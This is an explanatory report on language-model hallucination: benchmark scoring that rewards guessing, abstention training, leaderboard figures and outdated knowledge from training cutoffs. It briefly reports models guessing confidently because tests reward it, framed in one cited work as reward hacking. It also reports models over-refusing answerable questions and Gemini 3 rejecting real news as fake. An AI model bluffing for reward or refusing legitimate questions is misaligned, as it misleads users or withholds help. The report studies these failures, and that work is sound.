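Developers train a base model further to turn it into an assistant, which removes many errors but not all. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three current chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

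Kalai and colleagues argue that language models state falsehoods because most tests reward guessing. A right-or-wrong test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which model to release. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores higher on average when the search finds nothing useful.

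Their remedy is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, give zero for "I don't know" and state the rule in the question. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is three points, and answering is worthwhile above 75%. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as two.) The table applies both rules to questions about who runs Orrin Pumps, the invented company from earlier.

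| Answer | Probability of being correct | Right-or-wrong score | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name the corpus supports well | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A half-remembered name | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| A blind guess | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.96 | −2.92 |

A penalty deters only answers to which the model assigns too low a probability. The outdated answer "Joan Pike" still has a probability of 0.80, so even with *t* = 0.75 the model would give it and lose three points.

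In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a model benefits from abstaining. They had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so every model's accuracy fell. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same procedure raised every model's score.

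The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores can lead developers to reject a useful method, but weaker evidence that scoring taught the models to guess. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the questions stated penalties of three or nine points. They would have done better by abstaining on every question, so stating the penalty was not enough to stop these models from answering overconfidently.

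*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination but do not separate them experimentally. The two causes are that a model cannot retrieve a fact and that training rewards it for answering anyway. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

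Better tests may fix only part of the problem, because human preferences may also lead models to state falsehoods. Many developers train models on ratings from people, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that raters prefer responses that agree with them. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred a falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

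*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because all it can do is generate text, so different rewards would not help. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more probable. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused far more of Li's obscure questions than its predecessor did. The objection still raises a real difficulty, because refusals are useful only if they fall on the questions the model would get wrong, and rewards can achieve that only if something inside the model distinguishes those questions from the rest.

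### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computer program that returns an output for every input, and they assume a "ground truth", a computable rule that gives exactly one correct output for each input. In their definition, a model hallucinates if, however many examples of the rule it trains on, it still gets at least one input wrong.

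Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. List all the models in rows and all the questions in columns, then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. A small version with yes-or-no questions looks like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
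| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model C | No | No | **No** |
| Truth | No | No | Yes |

Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. The full proof extends the list indefinitely and includes each model at every stage of its training. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model makes infinitely many errors. This holds regardless of a model's size, design or amount of training data.

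"Hallucination is Inevitable", by Xu and colleagues, contains a valid proof, but it establishes less than the title suggests. For any language model, the proof constructs a rule that determines the correct answers, chosen so that the model gets some of them wrong. Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate because the formal world of the proof is part of the real one, but the proof doesn't show that the questions people actually ask follow such a rule.

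The number of errors a model can make is also a poor guide to how often they occur. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words, and on no others, would make infinitely many errors, but hardly any user would see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) draws this distinction in its title.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that any model that always answers yes or no must make infinitely many mistakes on the halting problem, which was not invented for this argument. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, an engineer could add a table of corrections for those cases, and the combination would solve the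 halting problem, which is impossible.

Both arguments are much weaker if a model may decline to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as an error whenever the truth is something else. They add that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world, which is also true of anyone who draws conclusions from limited evidence. They say their general theorem doesn't apply to models that receive knowledge from outside sources, such as a search engine or a database.

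Imamura showed that part of the impossibility remains even when a program may abstain. In ordinary arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may give any answer or abstain on the rest. Its yes answers would give a computable way to separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians have shown that there isn't one. A program that always finishes and never makes a mistake must therefore abstain on some questions that have a provable answer.

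If a system may abstain, computability theory limits how many questions it can answer. This limit does not apply everywhere. Imamura notes that some simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, have a procedure that settles every question. Questions about chief executives and birthdays are simpler still, because a finite table could hold all the answers. When a model invents one of these answers, the cause is its training or what it has stored, not a limit on what can be computed.

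### Signals inside the model

A model needs some internal sign of what it knows to abstain on the right questions, and there is good evidence that models have one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. This is compatible with the statistical account. Kalai and Vempala observe that even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text, so a false statement doesn't prove that the model had no internal sign that the statement was doubtful.

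*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this sign in the numbers a model computes as it reads a question. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break those numbers down into a few patterns, called directions, from a large learned set. Some directions tracked whether the model recognised the person or thing in the question as one it could recall facts about.

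Changing the strength of these directions while the model was running could make it refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This shows that the directions help cause refusals and are not merely correlated with them. They appear to work by disrupting attention heads, the components that normally carry facts about an entity to the point in the text where the answer begins.

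Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, but the same directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Later training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. This is evidence against the view in *Incentives or Ontology?* that changing the rewards cannot help.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model refused to answer, but features that responded to familiar names suppressed the refusal. When the researchers activated those features for an invented person, the model made up facts about him. They suggested that some hallucinations arise the same way without intervention, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model hasn't learned the requested fact.

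This kind of signal is about the entity, but a user usually wants a particular fact about it. Li's results showed that models had often learned the name of a place but not the year it was founded. A model might recognise Orrin Pumps from hundreds of articles about its products and still be unable to name the person who runs it. The signal doesn't prevent outdated answers either, since the model would probably recognise Joan Pike.

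Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat hallucination as one of several kinds of miscalibration. They distinguish a model's confidence in a particular claim from its estimate of its own competence, which should determine whether it answers, searches or asks for help. They offer this as a way to diagnose failures and do not claim that miscalibration is the only root cause. They also describe a dilemma in fixing the problem through training. A model that learns to reply "I don't know" may withhold facts it knows, while a model trained only on correct answers has to guess.

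## Measuring false answers and teaching models to abstain

A test that counts only correct answers does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, counts the two separately. Its results suggest that how many questions a model can answer correctly is largely unrelated to how readily it guesses instead of abstaining.

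### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any questions that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The test is closed-book, so the model gets no documents or tools. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

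A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and partly correct answers and abstentions score 0. The net score, officially the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

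$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, as with *t* = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' penalty formula.

### What the hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{abstained}}$$

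The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one, so it can be very high even for a model that is usually right. The newsletter item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. The model actually didn't answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of the whole test.

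The two measures can differ widely for the leading models of autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It abstained or was partly correct on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate is 22 divided by 32, or about 69%.

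Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the same board with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is *A*, it missed 1 − *A* of the questions and answered 11% of those wrongly:

$$A - 0.11\,(1 - A) = 0.54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = \frac{0.65}{1.11} \approx 0.59$$

Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Excluding partly correct answers, about 7% of the answers it gave were false, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1.

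Fable 5.1 got 9 percentage points more of the questions right than Carbon, but also 17 points more of them wrong. Carbon ranks higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 times the credit for a right one. Someone who can easily check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

Other organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about two hours later. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. None of these figures is comparable with the 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

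### Knowing more and guessing less

At launch, Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models. Only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions should not be compared directly. The shares of wrong answers in the table, and some of its other figures, were calculated from published figures using the arithmetic above.

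| Model | Version | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1, at launch | 16 | 22 | 26 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1, at launch | 39 | 49 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, at launch | 36 | 31 | 48 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 73 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11 | 54 |

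The best net score on version 1 rose from 5 to 44 in less than a year, with GPT-6 Astra just ahead of Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' final leaderboard for that version. Anthropic's gain came from knowledge. Fable 5.1 got far more questions right than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one. The same happened on a small scale between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, so the net score stayed level.

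Google's models improved by giving fewer wrong answers, with no gain in knowledge. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but net scores of 16 and 33. This implies that wrong answers fell from about 40% of the questions to 22%.

Li's probes showed that larger models recall more rare facts, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also found that they tended to be more accurate. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

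A low hallucination rate means little by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the last version 1 leaderboard, at 1%, and a model that never answered would score 0%. Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that never answered would still get 5 of the 15 points available for this test, while Fable 5.1 would get about 8.4 and Carbon about 10.3.

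### A milder penalty in SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, another closed-book test, in 2025. They took 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA after removing near-duplicates, correcting the answer key and balancing the topics. The questions are closer to general knowledge than to professional practice.

Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. The formula simplifies to

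$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{share correct}}{1 + \text{share attempted}}$$

A wrong answer lowers F1 only by raising the share of questions attempted. Another guess improves F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.30 therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 15% confident, and a model that knows less gains by guessing at even lower confidence.

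OpenAI reported in 2025 that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions on the original SimpleQA correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, but GPT-5-thinking-mini would have the higher F1 score (30 against 24) and the higher net score under AA-Omniscience's rule (−4 against −51).

Developers could train on SimpleQA Verified because all of it is public, while Artificial Analysis released only a tenth of its original question set. Across 86 models, it found that net scores on its public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is no sign so far that developers have trained on the public ones.

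### Ways to produce abstention

The most direct method is to penalise wrong answers during reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the average more likely. Suppose that of ten attempts, one is right, eight are wrong and one is "I don't know". If the right answer earns a point and the others earn nothing, the average is 0.1, and training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If wrong answers instead lose a point, the average is −0.7, so training discourages them and encourages "I don't know", though it still encourages the right answer most strongly.

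Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a three-way reward of this kind in *TruthRL*. Across four tests of factual knowledge, it reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary rewards can make models worse at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining unanswerable questions.

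A developer can also teach abstention by example. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answers to training questions with the correct answers. They then fine-tuned the model to express certainty after answering questions it had got right and uncertainty after those it had got wrong. These labels describe the model at the time of testing, so they become less accurate if later training adds or erases facts. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tried a related approach in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using unanswerable mathematics problems. Standard reinforcement learning had cut refusals by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data reversed much of that drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

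Another option is to have the model state its confidence and to discard answers below a threshold. This works only if stated confidence tracks accuracy, and without special training it often doesn't. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best model overall in their test, the average gap was 48 percentage points. Only 50% of its answers were right, so an average stated confidence of about 98% would produce this gap. No sensible threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones on that basis.

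Training can improve these numbers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* with each answer. They rewarded it with

$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². The model gains nothing by overstating its confidence, and since *p*² rises with *p*, it still does best by finding the most probable answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap fell to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

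The remaining method needs no training. A program sends the model the same question several times and keeps the answer only if the replies agree, as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment with two attempts per question. Suppose a model gives the right founding year for Orrin Pumps 80% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many years. Two attempts will both be right 64% of the time and will rarely agree on a wrong year. The check therefore removes nearly all the errors, but it lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to 64% and doubles the computation. It fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. In June 2026, for example, two attempts at naming Orrin's chief executive would usually agree on "Joan Pike".

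### The price in lost answers

AA-Omniscience shows how often a model abstains but not how many of those abstentions were justified. Know2Guess comes closer to measuring this because it mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Of its 1,080 test questions, 867 come from public question sets on subjects such as trivia, science and medicine, some with added distractions. The other 213 concern invented people and things or leave out information needed for an answer. One is about who painted a 2006 mural for the civic hall of Alderport, a town that doesn't exist.

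Qwen3-8B declined all 213 unanswerable questions, but it also declined 312 (36%) of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem, declining almost none of the answerable questions and only 11% of the unanswerable ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, answerable | Declined, answerable | Wrong, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 419 | 399 | 49 | 16 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 383 | 453 | 31 | 13 |
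| Qwen3-8B | 297 | 258 | 312 | 0 |

Meng and colleagues give one point for a correct answer or a justified abstention and none for anything else. Qwen3.5-9B comes first with 57%, and Qwen3-8B gets 47%. AA-Omniscience's rule would reverse the order, because Qwen3-8B has 39 more right answers than wrong ones and Qwen3.5-9B has only 4 more. Whether Qwen3-8B is too cautious therefore depends on how serious an error is.

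The figure of 36% also overstates what users lose, because a model may not know the answer to an answerable question, and then it is right to decline. Qwen3-8B was right on 54% of the questions it attempted, counting both answerable and unanswerable ones. At that rate, it would have correctly answered about 167 of the 312 questions it declined, though it would probably have done worse. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* that researchers still lack an adequate definition of where a model's knowledge ends, which makes this loss hard to measure.

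How often a model abstains depends partly on the wording and layout of the prompt. When Meng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a shorter prompt with the same options, without changing its weights, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. A different layout made the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B decline 94% of the unanswerable questions, but also 69% of the answerable ones.

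These models also may not have been relying on stored knowledge. A simple classifier using only words and letter sequences could rank an unanswerable question above an answerable one 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" revealed which questions were invented. The models could have learned similar cues, in which case they might do worse on a real question about an obscure company.

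### Outside the closed book

Short questions with fixed answers are easy to grade, but people often ask for explanations that contain dozens of claims. A model might reasonably give most of an explanation and flag one date as doubtful, but neither AA-Omniscience nor SimpleQA Verified would credit this. Tests with web search and tests of summarisation cover other kinds of error.

Closed-book results still matter when a model can search, because choosing search terms takes some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that thinks MCP stands for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" will search for the wrong term.

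These tests are weakest on facts that change. Jackson and colleagues favoured recent information when they built their question set, but fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information that first became public in 2025. A model could score well on the rest and still confidently give outdated answers, such as the name of last year's chief executive.

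## Training data with an end date

Models give stale answers because developers have to stop collecting text before they can train on it, and several more months pass before the public can use the model. By then some of what the model learned is out of date, and more becomes outdated the longer the model stays in use.

### From crawl to release

Most of a training corpus comes from the web, collected by crawlers, programs that repeatedly visit sites, copy their pages and follow their links. Anthropic (2026) lists public web text, public and private datasets, and text written by other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company then filtered the text and removed duplicates. A popular news story may appear on hundreds of sites, and if duplicates were left in, much of a model's training would be on copies.

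Next the developer trains a model to predict the corpus, then trains it further as an assistant and tests it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or attack computer systems. Outside organisations did some of the testing. Release can also take time. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and opened it to everyone in a second post on 13 October.

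Developers seldom publish a timetable for these stages, but a rough estimate is possible for DeepSeek's V3, which was released in late December 2024. The main training run took less than two months on 2,048 chips, according to DeepSeek's technical report (2024). *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of V3 on the news and found that its knowledge ended around the start of July 2024. That leaves about four of the six months before release for preparing data, later training and testing, or somewhat less if the corpus continued past July.

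Current models show a similar lag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give a cutoff and a release date for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and LLM Reference's catalogue *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026) gives its release date. The dates for Google come from the company's training-data summary for Gemini 3 Pro and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

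| Model | Declared cutoff | Release | Months from end of cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 9–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | August 2026 | 4–5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reported in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. But a newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1. Models also stay in use for a long time. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its most recent knowledge will be 14 months old.

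Monthly retraining would shorten the gap, but a developer that started from scratch would pay for the whole run again to add one month of text to decades of it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Training the existing model on the new text alone costs less but risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill. Pęzik and colleagues cite both cost and forgetting to explain why major updates are rare. The developer would also have to repeat the assistant training and safety tests for each new version. Many customers don't want a model that changes every month, because they have built software around its behaviour. OpenAI offers fixed snapshots of its models for this reason.

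### Why knowledge ends before the cutoff

Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of its training data and one for the end of what it calls reliable knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but Anthropic lists the model's knowledge cutoff as February 2025. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.7 Flash a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains its knowledge may extend only to January 2025, the cutoff of the Gemini 3 family.

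One cause is that old pages stay online. Suppose three new web pages a month have named the chief executive of Orrin Pumps since 2015. A crawl at the end of April 2026, soon after Martin Doyle replaced Joan Pike, would find about 400 pages naming Pike and six naming Doyle. If news of the appointment added another 20, pages naming Pike would still outnumber those naming Doyle by about 15 to one. A model trained on that crawl may well answer "Joan Pike", even though its corpus contains the right answer.

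Crawlers also copy old pages many times over the years. Deduplication can miss these copies, because a new menu or a corrected comma can make an old page look new. Recent events are underrepresented because most of the writing about them doesn't exist yet. Profiles, court cases, textbooks and encyclopedia entries follow over months or years. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed that models store much less about facts that appear less often in their training data.

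*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' effective cutoffs by finding which month's versions of Wikipedia pages each model predicted best, meaning with the lowest loss. A model that predicts the wording of 2019 better than the wording of 2022 has an effective cutoff for Wikipedia in 2019. For several models, the best-predicted month was well before the cutoff their developers had declared. Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to old material in new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and to near-identical copies that deduplication had missed. Their method needs the probabilities that a model gives to each token, so it works mainly on open models.

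LLMLagBench needs only a model's answers. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model turn them into about 8,400 questions, and selected by hand 1,713 that nobody could have reliably answered before the event. One question asks for the date of an actor's death. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500. An algorithm then searched the scores, ordered by event date, for sudden, lasting drops.

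| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff stated by the model | Detected drops | Refusals after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
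| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

For GPT-4o, all three dates match. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, knowledge declined ten months before the declared cutoff, but the model kept answering most questions about later events. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with this pattern was trained mainly on text up to early 2023 and then given a smaller update.

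A model's first drop may mark the end of a training phase, but 12 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first drop in February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. A change in the mix of questions, or in a source they all used, would be a better explanation. The later drops vary from model to model and are more trustworthy. They can still mislead when a model refuses questions about events it knows, so Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately.

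*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model's actual cutoff can also fall a few months after the stated one, so in a forecasting test, its training data may already include the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. The stated cutoff is advice to users and doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

Asking a model for its own training cutoff is even less reliable. Several models tested in LLMLagBench, including gpt-oss-120b, gave a date in autumn 2021. That was the cutoff of the first ChatGPT, and many web pages repeat it. The models probably gave this answer because a training corpus contains a lot of text about earlier chatbots but can contain little about the model being trained on it.

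### Errors about time

*Static Models, Dynamic World* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models handle time, distinguishes four situations, based on whether a model can get the answer to a question from its weights and whether it can get any premise about time that the question depends on. The examples here are about Orrin Pumps in June 2026, for a model whose corpus ends in December 2025.

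| Situation | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reasoning | Who ran Orrin in 2020? | Nothing beyond its weights |
| Answer recency | Who runs Orrin now? | A recent document |
| Premise anchoring | Who ran Orrin five years ago? | Today's date |
| World indeterminacy | Who will run Orrin in 2040? | Nothing can help, since nobody knows |

The division is useful because a search engine helps with the second question, a date in the prompt helps with the third, and for the fourth a model should either abstain or give an openly uncertain forecast.

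Even when the weights hold everything needed, a model may give an answer from the wrong year. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a fact *f* as drifted for a model if the correct answer has changed since the cutoff:

$$a^*(f, t_{\text{cutoff}}) \neq a^*(f, t_{\text{now}})$$

It then separates outdated answers that were correct at the cutoff from those that were already wrong. "Joan Pike" was correct at the cutoff, so careful questioning could not draw Doyle's name from that model. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left before the cutoff, and the corpus may well have recorded his departure.

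*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined this second kind in open-weight models. In the cases it covers, the weights held both the old fact and the newer one, but the models gave the old one by default. The researchers used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another, to find where a hint about time could change the answer. They conclude that the failure lies in which stored fact the model outputs, and that it has a specific location inside the model. Better prompting or training could therefore fix some stale answers without adding new text.

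A model can also give the correct name but the wrong dates. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on current facts and the dates that went with them. Their scores on questions drawn from Wikipedia fell by 21.7% on average when the date had to be right too.

Outdated knowledge is hardest to notice when a question doesn't seem to be about time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The model relied on outdated American standards, which allow more lead, and its answer showed no uncertainty. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. Few users would think to search for something newer, and a model with a search tool might not search either.

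#### What year is it?

A model needs the current date to work out someone's age or the time since an event. Most chatbots receive it in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested how much this changes which year a model treats as the present. One measure was the model's answer when asked for the year, and the other was the year implied by its verb tenses. A model that favours "opened" after "In 2023 the museum" and "will open" after "In 2025 the museum" treats the present as somewhere between those years.

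Across 13 base models, the year inferred from tense fell on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. In models that had gone through assistant training, both the inferred year and the year the model gave when asked directly came within a year of the end of the data used for that later stage. Across 351 target years, stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer 94.6% of the time but changed the year inferred from tense only 1.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved the inferred year to the target in one of eight models. A chatbot can therefore give today's date correctly and still write about last spring as if it were in the future.

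An implausible date in the system prompt can lower a model's accuracy. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied that date and gave models standard tests, including school mathematics problems in which the date is irrelevant. With dates such as the year 1342 or 3846, two small Llama models lost accuracy, largely because they refused to answer or disputed the date. In the 18 combinations of date and test where their accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points, between 11% and 52% of replies were refusals or disputes about the date. Plausible dates caused no statistically significant loss, and neither did odd dates with models from four other developers, so the problem mostly affects researchers and careless programmers.

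#### Disbelief

Some models deny that recent events happened. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy described trying Gemini 3 before its release with the search tool switched off. It would not accept that the year was 2025 and dismissed the news articles he showed it as fakes. It accepted the date only after he turned on search. When a model has only its training data to rely on, surprising real news is hard to distinguish from a user's attempt to deceive it, and developers train models to resist false claims.

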